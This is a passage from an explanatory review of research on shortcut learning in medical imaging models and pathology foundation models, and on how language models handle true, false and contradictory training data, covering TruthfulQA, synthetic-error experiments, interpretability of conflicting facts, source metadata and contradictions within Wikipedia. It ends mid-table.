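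These edits were made to individual images, so they do not measure how much of the model's overall performance came from markers or shoulders. The researchers also trained a separate network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and borders. The data therefore contained real signs of disease alongside features that were easier to use.

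*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* automates part of this search with classifiers that each detect one kind of difference, such as image sharpness. If a classifier that responds only to sharpness can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains a sharpness shortcut. The researchers found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive cases for the Spanish dataset that misled DeGrave's models. The two findings are compatible because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative cases from another collection, and a test for sharpness and contrast would not reveal a difference in markers or positioning.

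Once developers know about a shortcut, they can try to train models not to use it. *Deep Learning Models for COVID-19 Chest X-ray Classification* penalised models for learning features that distinguish the original datasets, which raised the AUC on unseen data by up to 0.13 and worked better than masking everything outside the lungs. But when source and diagnosis match perfectly, a model that learns to ignore every difference between the sources must also ignore the disease. DeGrave and colleagues rule out a popular group of related methods for this reason. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend preventing the problem by having every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases.

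### Pathology models trained without diagnoses

Since the pandemic, much of this research has moved to pathology, where doctors diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. A pathology foundation model learns from a very large number of scanned slides, usually with no diagnoses attached. It converts each small image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar images should get similar embeddings. Hospitals and companies can then train a small diagnostic classifier on the embeddings.

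This first stage uses no diagnoses, so the model can't learn from it that one hospital has more cancer. But laboratories differ in their dyes, procedures and scanners, and a model trained to tell images apart will tend to encode those differences too.

To measure how strongly, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, selected 2,000 small images covering five cancer types from five medical centres. For each image they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours, and calculated a robustness index:

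R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts cover all 2,000 images. If the average image had 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index would be 0.75. An index above 1 means cancer type influences the embeddings more than the centre does. In this dataset, random embeddings would score about 1, because a random neighbour has a 21% chance of sharing an image's cancer type and the same chance of sharing its centre.

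Only one of the ten foundation models, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. The lowest score mentioned is 0.74, for Phikon-v2, whose predecessor scored 0.84. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

The centre also affected diagnoses. De Jong's team assigned each image the most common cancer type among its neighbours, then examined the neighbours that led to wrong answers. For the two cancer types with images from all five centres, about 20% of these misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified image if the centre had no effect. In Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones came from the same centre.

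This method relies heavily on neighbours, and a classifier that learns which parts of the embedding to use might avoid the problem. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (*Do Center Biases Propagate?*, 2026) tested trained classifiers on whole slides, using six foundation models and four cancer datasets with two centres each. They built training sets in which centre and diagnosis were increasingly associated, but always tested on slides where the two were unrelated. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when centre and diagnosis are independent and 1 when they match perfectly. V is 0.8 for the pool from hospitals A and B above, and about 0.49 for the Mount Sinai and NIH pneumonia images.

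Accuracy generally fell as the association grew, so the centre information in the embeddings affected the final diagnosis. CONCH and KEEP, two models trained on images together with text, lost little accuracy on one breast cancer dataset even when the association was strong. Accuracy fell substantially for most other combinations of model and dataset.

### Larger datasets and later corrections

Training on more data seems to make models more robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises an analysis of 20 pathology models by Kömen and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness, though none of the models was fully robust. The correlation doesn't show that the amount of data was the cause, since models trained on more data may also differ in design and in the variety of hospitals their data came from.

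A model can learn shortcuts even when its training images come from many hospitals. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive, has tissue from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each of the archive's site codes stands for one institution and one cancer type. A model that can identify the site code from an image can therefore use it to predict the diagnosis. Adding another institution that contributes only one cancer type would add another shortcut.

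Averages can also hide failures on individual images. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measured robustness image by image. Every model tested that works on small sections of a slide had some images where a confounding factor, such as staining or the scanner, mattered more than biology, including models in which biology usually dominated.

Corrections applied after training have had mixed results. Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, a method from genetics that estimates how each centre shifts and stretches the data, then removes those effects while trying to preserve biological differences. It lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset. Across all 48, the score fell by an average of 0.63 percentage points. ComBat helped in 9 of 12 combinations on one breast cancer dataset but in only 1 of 12 on another.

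One likely reason is that centre and disease are correlated in the data. If 90% of hospital A's patients are sick and 10% of hospital B's are, the average difference between their images reflects the illness as well as the scanners, and a correction may remove some of both. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully remove a centre's influence afterwards, because patients differ between hospitals and so the parts of an embedding that encode the centre probably also carry medical information.

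The contrastive fine-tuning study tries to separate the two with better data. Its method, SPECTRA, trains the model to give similar embeddings to images of matching spots of tissue under several stains and scanners. Because the tissue is the same, any difference within a matched set must come from the stain or the scanner, and the model can learn to ignore it without needing a diagnosis. The study reports better robustness and better performance on later tasks. However, matched images can't correct for differences between patients, so a hospital that treats older or sicker people could still leave a recognisable pattern in its slides.

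## A training corpus with right and wrong answers to the same problems

The hospital datasets misled models even though most of their labels were correct. Text from the web also contains mistakes, often alongside correct answers to the same question. A model that only matched frequencies would repeat the mistakes as often as they appeared in training. Yet chatbots often answer correctly on subjects where people make many mistakes, so training itself may favour the truth. A clean way to test this is to build a corpus in which right and wrong answers are equally common.

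### Copying common misconceptions

An older view is that models copy people's mistakes. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely in the model's training data. Unlike ordinary failures, such as getting a multiplication wrong, imitative falsehoods should become more common as a model learns its training text better.

The researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model they tested was a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. "No comment" counted as a truthful answer, but only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative.

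Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but unhelpful, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers chose the questions, because for 437 of the 817 they discarded candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. But larger models also did worse in other families, which played no part in choosing the questions.

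The trend has not lasted. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by Evans, Chua and Lin, reports that the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now often score highest. Developers fine-tune these models heavily after pretraining, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of pretraining alone. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), by TurnTrout, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the benchmark's original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, a shortcut much like using a hospital's mark on an X-ray. The 58% figure doesn't have this problem, because it comes from written answers that people judged.

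TruthfulQA can't separate the effect of an answer's truth from the effect of its frequency, because nobody counted how often each answer appeared in the training data. The web may contain more sentences saying that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck than sentences denying it.

### Why truth might be easier to compress

The hypothesis that training favours truth starts from a link between prediction and compression. With base-2 logarithms, the cross-entropy loss is the number of bits an ideal compression program would need to store the text using the model's predictions. A token the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token it gave 1/8 takes three.

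Right answers often follow a compact rule. One method gives the right answer to every multiplication problem, but careless mistakes have to be stored one by one. Suppose a corpus has 5,000 problems, each with one right and one wrong answer, and each wrong answer takes one of ten forms at random. Recording the form of each wrong answer takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, or about 16,600 bits for the whole corpus. If every wrong answer instead follows the same false rule, only that rule has to be recorded.

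In the first version of the study, Krestnikov proposed that training favours whichever set of answers has the shorter description. Correct answers would then have an advantage over inconsistent errors but not over consistent ones.

### Random and coherent errors

Krestnikov tested the idea by training models from scratch on step-by-step solutions to problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In a second corpus, each problem appeared only once, and half the solutions were wrong. All solutions had the same format, so the models could not use style to tell which were correct.

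The wrong solutions came in two kinds. Random errors changed a step in an unpredictable way. Coherent errors followed one false rule in every problem of the same type, for example by multiplying only the first term inside a bracket. The problem 3(2x + 5) − 4x shows the difference:

| Solution | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6x + 15 − 4x | 2x + 15 |
| Random error | 6x + 15 − 4x | 2x + 11 |
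| Coherent error | 6x + 5 − 4x | 2x + 5 |

The main experiments used models similar in design to GPT-2, with 3.5 million, 12 million, 26 million and 86 million weights. Krestnikov usually trained each one four times from different random starting points.

### A misleading way to count

An obvious test is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the right answer and to one wrong answer. In the first version of the study, the largest model assigned the right answer a higher probability in 85% of pairs after training on random errors, but in only 51% after training on coherent ones. This looked like a strong preference for truth that disappeared when the errors were coherent.

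The comparison is misleading because random errors take many forms. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of ten false answers a probability of 0.05. The correct answer is ten times as likely as any single false answer, so the model prefers it in 100% of pairs. But half the training solutions were correct, so the model has only matched their frequencies. A coherent error has just one form, so it would get the entire remaining 0.5, and neither answer would have an advantage.

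The later version of the study therefore compares the correct answer with all the false ones together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false answers))

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference. Calculating the share requires a list of every wrong answer the error-making program could have produced for each problem. Such a list is possible for artificial mathematics but not for mistakes on the web.

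The share can also be too low, because a model that is bad at mathematics gives some probability to wrong answers when it can't work out the right one. To measure this effect, Krestnikov trained models on a corpus with no false answers, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% for the largest model but only 64.1% for the smallest. A share above 50% is therefore good evidence of a preference for the correct answer, but a share below 50% may only mean that the model is bad at mathematics.

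### A modest preference

When the errors were random, the correct answer's share was 59.0% for the largest model on the main corpus. The table also gives the results for the second corpus, where each problem appeared only once.

| Weights | Random errors, main corpus | Random errors, second corpus | Coherent errors, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
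| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

On the main corpus, the three smaller models showed no preference for truth. The smallest gave the correct answer less than a fifth of the probability, yet that answer won about 72% of pairs, so the pair test would have badly misrepresented the model. On the second corpus, the correct answer's share of the probability was already above half at 12 million weights. Krestnikov regards the effect as established only at 86 million, where it appears on both corpora.

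The preference disappeared when the errors were coherent. Long answers tend to get lower probabilities than short ones, so Krestnikov looked separately at problems whose right and wrong answers were equally long. On these, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3% on the main corpus and between 49.3% and 49.9% on the second. The main coherent rules did about as well as the truth at every size.

The two kinds of error also responded differently to changes in frequency. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. The pair test is fair here because there is only one false answer. With random errors, the largest model favoured the correct answer more than its frequency would predict, even when wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones four to one. Frequency matching would then give the correct answer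 a share of 20%, but the model gave it 36.1%.

The 59.0% figure comes from problems the model had seen in training. In a separate experiment, Krestnikov trained models on 500,000 texts and tested them on new problems, again counting only answers of equal length. The model with 86 million weights gave the correct answer 45.5% of the time, and one with 202 million did so 48.5% of the time. Only models with a newer design, Qwen3, scored clearly above half, at 56.8% with 418 million weights and 54.9% with 474 million. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million weights scored 51.2%, too close to half to count as a preference. Network design seems to matter as well as size, though the GPT-2-style model also did worse than the Qwen3 models when the training data contained no errors.

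### A consistent error that did worse than the truth

One coherent error did not fit the pattern. Krestnikov built four corpora whose errors took progressively longer to describe, starting with a single false rule. If the compression hypothesis is right, the correct answer should have no advantage over the single false rule but should gain one as the errors take longer to describe.

The largest model gave the correct answer 55.6% of the time when the errors followed a single rule, then 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% as the errors became more complicated. With the single rule, the three smaller models also favored the correct answer, giving it between 57.5% and 63.0% of the time. The right and wrong answers were almost exactly the same length, and weak mathematical ability could only have lowered these percentages. So models can favor correct answers even when the wrong ones follow one rule throughout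 a corpus, although this preference was weaker in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

### Errors that a model can learn to predict

Unlike coherent errors, random errors take many forms, and nothing in a problem predicts which form its error will take. Krestnikov tried to separate these two properties using what the study calls a "learnable selector", in models with up to 3.08 billion weights.

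For a multiplication, the wrong answer was the right answer plus one of ten fixed amounts, and a digit in the problem determined which. If the digit 4 selected "add 7", for example, the wrong answer to 23 × 14 would be 329 instead of 322. A model that has learned the pattern can predict which amount was added.

To see how well the models had learned the pattern, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct answer with that of the one wrong answer the pattern selected. A frequency-matching model that had not learned the pattern would give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of the ten wrong forms 0.05, as in the earlier example, and score 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 91%. A model that had learned it fully would score 50%. The larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, scored between 64% and 72%, so they had learned the pattern only in part. When the pattern depended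 on three digits, they scored about 90% or higher, which suggests that they had barely learned it.

The share against all the false answers fell below half when the pattern depended on one digit, but returned to about half when it used two or three digits and was harder to learn. This fits the idea that correct answers have an advantage when errors are unpredictable, not merely varied. But it doesn't show that the models preferred predictable falsehoods. The correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer selected, and the models may have been less sure of the correct answer. The random and predictable errors also came from separate sets of problems, which may have differed in difficulty.

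### The argument that Krestnikov withdrew

The first version's most striking evidence for compression came from varying the number of false rules. Each rule was simple, but the program chose at random which one to apply to each problem. Using two rules instead of one raised the smallest model's score in the pair test from 47% to 78%. Krestnikov attributed the increase to the extra information needed to record which rule applied to each problem.

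The share does not support that explanation:

| False rules | Pairs won by the correct answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 78% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 85% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88% | 38.7% |

With two rules, a frequency-matching model would give each false answer 25% and the correct answer 50%, so the correct answer would be more probable in every pair. A preference for truth is therefore not needed to explain the jump. The share may fall later because the smallest model is weak at mathematics, and a longer list of false answers gives it more wrong answers to mistakenly assign probability to.

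Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows as errors become harder to compress. The first version had supported it with the finding that the correct answer won more pairs where the file-compression program gzip compressed the correct solutions better than the wrong ones. Across the five corpora in the table, that relationship reversed when the share replaced the pair score, though five points are too few to be sure of the reversal. The current version keeps compression only as a possible interpretation of the difference between random and coherent errors.

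The loss calculation also counts against the original argument. In the example with ten false answers, the average loss is 1.84 when the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 50%. If it assigns 59% and splits the rest evenly among the false answers, the loss rises slightly, to 1.86. The lowest-loss prediction therefore matches the answers' frequencies even when the errors are very hard to compress. The largest model's preference for the correct answer is a small departure from this minimum, and it more likely comes from what is easy for a limited network to learn than from the loss itself.

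### How scattered errors cancel out

A model with no preference for truth can still give mostly true answers, because developers rarely use its probabilities unchanged. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote among the people who wrote the training data. A model trained on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000 played at a rating of about 1,500 when the temperature was close to zero. Different players blunder in different ways, so the best move in a position often gets more votes than any single blunder.

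The same calculation for right and wrong answers gives the following chances of a correct reply:

| What the model has learned | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 50%, ten false answers at 5% each | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| Correct 50%, one false answer at 50% | 50% | 50% | A tie |
| Correct 40%, one false answer at 60% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

The vote removes errors that few experts share, but it amplifies an error that many of them make. According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), the improvement depends on the experts' errors being uncorrelated. A chess model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players, which its developers attribute to less variety in the players' moves.

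Krestnikov saw a similar difference when the models wrote their own solutions under greedy decoding. At 86 million weights, models trained with random errors solved about 53% of the problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved about 36%. So the pair test was a poor measure of preference, but it did indicate whether the correct answer is the most likely single answer, which matters to users.

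Many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA resemble coherent errors. People who believe that breaking a mirror brings bad luck agree that the bad luck lasts seven years, so their statements reinforce one another instead of supporting different wrong answers. The erroneous term "vegetative electron microscopy" also has a single form.

### From small models to large ones

The experiments on ordinary text support only part of the result. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced the names of people, places and other things. The replacements were random in one version and consistent in the other, where France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. After training on a mixture of true and altered paragraphs, models favoured the true version in 70% to 71% of pairs with random replacements and in 46% to 49% of pairs with consistent ones.

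The second result is informative because each paragraph had only one false version. It suggests that training may not favour truth over consistent falsehoods in ordinary prose, as in mathematics. The first result has the same flaw as the original pair test, and nobody could list every possible random version of a whole paragraph. Krestnikov tried calculating the true version's share for paragraphs with a single replaced name, averaging 2,764 possible false versions. Even models trained only on true paragraphs gave the true version 6% or less, when it should have been close to 100%. Whether training favours truth over scattered errors in ordinary prose therefore remains untested.

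The models were also small and learned only from artificial mathematics. The largest had 3.08 billion weights, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 in 2020. Larger models may handle random errors better because they are better at working out the correct answer. There is less reason to expect improvement with coherent errors, where results stayed near half from 3.5 million to 474 million weights. Neither result accounts for fine-tuning, in which developers can reward true answers directly.

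In real documents, unlike in these corpora, one false statement can be a sign that the next is false too. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked for this pattern in news articles whose events other researchers had labelled as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is only indirect evidence, because such labels normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place would count as "false".

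They then trained small models on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random. The models first memorised the correct facts. Later they learned to represent whether the first fact in a pair was correct, and used this to set their confidence in the second. If a model can tell which documents are unreliable, it can lower its loss by predicting errors in those documents and correct answers elsewhere, instead of predicting the same mix of the two in every document.

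Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "truth" in this experiment means the answer that appears most often for a given subject. A model that learned to tell true from false this way would still treat a misconception as true if most of its training documents repeated it.

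## Invented biographies that contradict each other

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou invented a man named Niels Cavalli for *Where Knowledge Collides*, which examines what happens inside a language model that has learned two conflicting biographies of him. In one he studied economics at the University of Ukopnwm, and in the other he studied finance at the University of Ohfgrgr. Krestnikov's models could work out the right answer to a mathematics problem, but no model could use reasoning to determine where Cavalli studied.

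### Two versions in one set of weights

The researchers wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people in the style of short Wikipedia articles. Half the people had one biography, and the other half had two that disagreed about the person's university or employer. The universities, companies and birthplaces had names made of random letters, so the models could not have learned about them earlier. No two of these names began with the same token, so the first token of an answer showed which version the model was giving.

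The researchers fine-tuned four models with between 1.2 billion and 4 billion weights (GPT-2 XL, OPT-2.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B) on all 3,000 biographies. For comparison, they trained a clean copy of each model on only one biography per person.

The conflicted models learned both versions. When a prompt led up to the disputed detail, GPT-2 XL gave one version an average probability of 43% and the other 41%. In the other three models, the two averages differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Frequency matching predicts these nearly equal probabilities, since each version had appeared in one biography. The clean models gave their single version 60% to 66%.

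Equal averages could also arise if a model remembered only one version for each person. To check, the researchers worded each prompt in five ways. As with Anna Weir's birthplace, rewording the prompt changed which version was the top answer for 49% of the people with GPT-2 XL, and for 65% to 69% with the other models.

### Reading the prediction at each layer

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL). At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

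The logit lens is a technique that applies this final conversion early, to see what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. For Cavalli, it works as follows:

1. Give the model his biography up to the words "University of".
2. Take the residual stream at the last position, after layer 20 for example.
3. Apply the final matrix and softmax to it.
4. Record the probabilities of "Uk" and "Oh", the first tokens of the two universities.
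5. Repeat for every layer.

In symbols, the probabilities at layer l are

P = softmax(W x)

where x is the residual stream at that layer and W is the final matrix. The researchers also took readings before and after each part of a layer. If the probability of "Uk" is 30% before an attention part and 42% after it, that part contributed 12 percentage points. In GPT-2 XL, the largest contributions came from attention parts in the second half of the network.

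They then used entropy to compare how certain the clean and conflicted models were at each layer. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one token and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the entropy of both models fell at the same rate until layer 40. In the last eight layers, the clean model's entropy kept falling towards zero, while the conflicted model's rose towards 1. The other three models followed a similar pattern.

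Pham and colleagues suggest that the model forms a prediction early and that the competing version affects it only near the end. However, the logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers, so the competition could begin sooner, in a form that the final matrix does not reveal.

### Swapping activations to test cause

The logit lens shows where a prediction changes, but not whether the components at that point determine the answer. Activation patching tests this by replacing a component's activations, the numbers it produces while the model processes a prompt. Suppose the model says that Cavalli attended Ohfgrgr:

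1. Find another person in the data who attended Ukopnwm and has only one biography.
2. Run the model on that person's prompt and save the output of one attention layer.
3. Run the model on Cavalli's prompt again, but replace that layer's output at the last position with the saved one.
4. Let the later layers finish, and check whether the answer has changed to Ukopnwm.

If the answer changes, that layer can determine which version the model gives. But the saved output may also carry information about the other person. Cross-model patching avoids this problem by taking the output from the clean model as it processes Cavalli's own prompt.

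The researchers repeated the cross-model test on real subjects, using passages from a dataset that Marjanović, Yu and colleagues introduced in *DYNAMICQA* (2024). They created the conflicts by replacing the correct answer in some passages with a false one. They also patched individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. For each answer, they chose the 30 most influential heads in the network. The table shows how often cross-model patching changed the answer to the other version.

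| Model | Best single layer, invented people | Best single layer, real subjects | 30 heads, invented people | 30 heads, real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

In every model, the most influential layer was among the last few, which is consistent with the logit lens results. Choosing heads from several layers worked much better than replacing one whole layer, so the decision seems to be spread across layers.

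Patching was much less effective on real subjects. One likely reason is that pretraining had already exposed the models to these subjects, an unknown number of times and in unknown versions, so even the "clean" model may have contained conflicting information. The researchers also found fewer heads that supported only one version. In OPT-2.7B, about 14 of the 30 selected heads did so for invented people, but only 7 for real subjects. Differences in scoring may also explain part of the gap, because the researchers compared whole names for real subjects and only the first token for invented people.

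Pham and colleagues also looked for a part of the network that handles conflicts in general by selecting attention heads that were influential for at least half the people. Patching these heads changed 5% to 52% of the answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of those about real subjects. They conclude, tentatively, that separate groups of components retrieve each version and that the stronger signal determines the answer. They intervened only on attention heads, but in the account that Zucchet and colleagues draw on, the feed-forward layers store the facts. These results are therefore better evidence of where two versions compete than of where the model stores them.

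### What decides which version wins

Cavalli's two biographies were alike in number and style, but real documents rarely are. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a model favoured newspaper-style biographies over novel-style ones even though each version appeared in five texts, so frequency could not explain the preference. The model also favoured newspapers over social media posts in 60.7% of test statements, scientific reports over novels in 61.8%, and correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%. It had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. In tests on several models from one family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

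Li and colleagues propose that formal texts agree with the rest of the training data more often, and that models learn to use style as a sign of this agreement. They tested this idea with cues that had no prior meaning. Each biography began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from group A or group B. For some people, the researchers added neutral biographies that supported one group's version. For the rest, the model saw only one biography from each group.

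When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, the model favoured neither group's version of the remaining people. When they mostly supported group A, the model favoured group A's version of the remaining people, although nothing else in the data supported it. The model could learn this even when the only cue was whether a newspaper's volume number was above 1,000. The same method removed the preference for newspaper style over novels when support was equal, and reversed it when the novels had nine times as much support.

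So a model is more likely to give an answer when more documents state it, and also when it appears in the kind of document that usually agrees with the majority. The model could therefore come to favor a source that repeats popular misconceptions for the same reason it favors an accurate one.

Does this learned trust affect how much a model absorbs from later documents? Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with a model of 2.8 billion weights. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and wrote definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Training had two stages:

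- In stage one, the model saw definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag fitted the answers, so if "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag did not fit.
- In stage two, the model saw definitions of new aliases with both tags, but no questions.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear, and nothing in stage two had rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The difference disappeared when the researchers made the tags uninformative in stage one. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the answers it had seen.

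The best-supported explanation concerns the direction in which each training example changes the weights. After stage one, the change from a definition with the reliable tag was closer in direction to the change from questions about the same alias, so learning the definition also improved the answers. It seems less likely that the model recalls the tag when it answers, because probes could not recover the tag from the model's activations in the standard set-up.

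One puzzling result is that definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag when the researchers asked the model directly whose name an alias stood for. The model may have learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag more than it learned to favor those with the reliable one.

The order of the text mattered in both studies. Li and colleagues found that the model grouped newspapers by their record only when the newspaper's name came at the start of the biography. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found an effect only when the person's real name came last in the definition. A language model predicts text from left to right, so a cue at the end can't help it predict what came before. So a correction at the foot of a web page may do little to change what a model learns from the page, though neither study tested this.

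Both studies used small artificial datasets. *Believe It or Not* implanted false claims with thousands of documents and found that apparent credibility mattered little.

### Adding source labels to training text

If models can learn to use a source's name, developers could label every training document with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes a model with 1.6 billion weights that was trained on documents labeled with their web domains for the first 90% of training and on plain text for the remaining 10%. It matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. The plain text at the end was necessary, because a model trained with labels throughout scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions without labels, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model.

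The labels also made it possible to steer the model. On commonsense questions, it scored 54.7% with no label in the prompt, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. But invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also improved its answers, so an address only has to sound suitable, as with the invented agencies in the study by Schuster and colleagues.

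Evidence on which labels help is mixed. According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Topic labels and scores for educational quality made no noticeable difference to training speed. The result for topics conflicts with the earlier study, in which machine-written topics worked about as well as web domains. The result for quality scores matters more here because, of these labels, they are the closest to a rating of reliability.

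Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that models trained with labels became worse at inferring the kind of document from a short stretch of text, which may matter for chatbots because many of the questions people ask them are short.

These results concern general performance, not contradictory facts. Mukherjee and colleagues came closer to testing contradictions by using facts that differ between countries, and found that labels in training helped only slightly. The gain was even smaller in models with 1 billion weights, at 1.7 percentage points.

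Adding source names later, to retrieved documents, may achieve even less. In *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026), models used dates without being told to, but they used provenance information in 0% of cases without instructions and 3% with them. The proposed reason is that predicting text often requires comparing dates but never directly requires judging a source. However, Schuster and colleagues found that source names affected a model's choice between two conflicting tables. The two results could both be right if the preference between sources is too weak to show outside a forced choice.

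*DebugLM* (2026) uses labels differently, training a model on tagged datasets so that, in a developer mode, the model outputs which dataset a response came from. This could help a developer trace two contradictory answers to their sources, but it would not show which answer was right.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English edition conflict with another fact there. In one case, a table dated the title Duke of Châtellerault to 1492, but François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born that year, received the title in 1515.

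Wikipedia has far too many facts for anyone to compare them all with one another. The researchers built a system called CLAIRE, which uses a language model to narrow the search:

1. It takes a short statement that contains a single fact.
2. It searches Wikipedia for related passages and uses what it finds to choose the next search, for up to ten steps.
3. Along the way, it gathers details that distinguish people or things with similar names, and explains technical terms.
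4. It gives the statement a score for how likely a contradiction is, and a person checks the evidence.

From a random sample of 700 facts, CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them as contradictions. Allowing for the margin of error, the rate is between 1.6% and 5.0%, which would mean 38 million to 122 million contradictory facts across the encyclopedia. The true figure could be higher, because CLAIRE misses some contradictions.

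The researchers also collected 331 confirmed contradictions from Wikipedia's list of especially important articles. Of these, 54.7% involved numbers, and in 23.0% the two figures differed by only one unit, often a year. Another 6.0% involved the identity of a person, place or organisation.

Nearly half of the 44 flagged facts were false alarms. CLAIRE and the simpler systems tested alongside it often confused people or things that shared a name, the same kind of mistake that may have produced the false summary about Ashley MacIsaac. CLAIRE also compared statements about different dates, and treated reports of what two people believed as contradictory facts. On a test set, its AUC was 0.751, where 0.5 is random guessing. Still, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions in the same time with CLAIRE than with their usual tools.

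Contradictions also affect the tests researchers use to measure accuracy. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported conflict with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. A model could therefore be marked wrong for repeating what another Wikipedia article says.

### Errors, changes and disputes

Two statements can conflict because one is wrong, because the facts changed, or because the question is disputed. For example, a country's head of state may have changed between 2015 and 2025, and historians may disagree about who started a war. A model should correct errors, date facts that change, and present both positions in a dispute.

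Marjanović and colleagues used editing histories to separate these cases. They classed a fact as static if its entry in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, had no edits, and as temporal if it had more than one. For disputable facts, they searched controversial Wikipedia articles for changes that another editor had reversed, then filtered out likely vandalism and rewording. They asked three models each question with and without a passage that contained an answer. The table shows how often a model switched to the passage's answer.

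| Kind of fact | Questions | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 2,500 | 78.4% | 70.5% | 61.5% |
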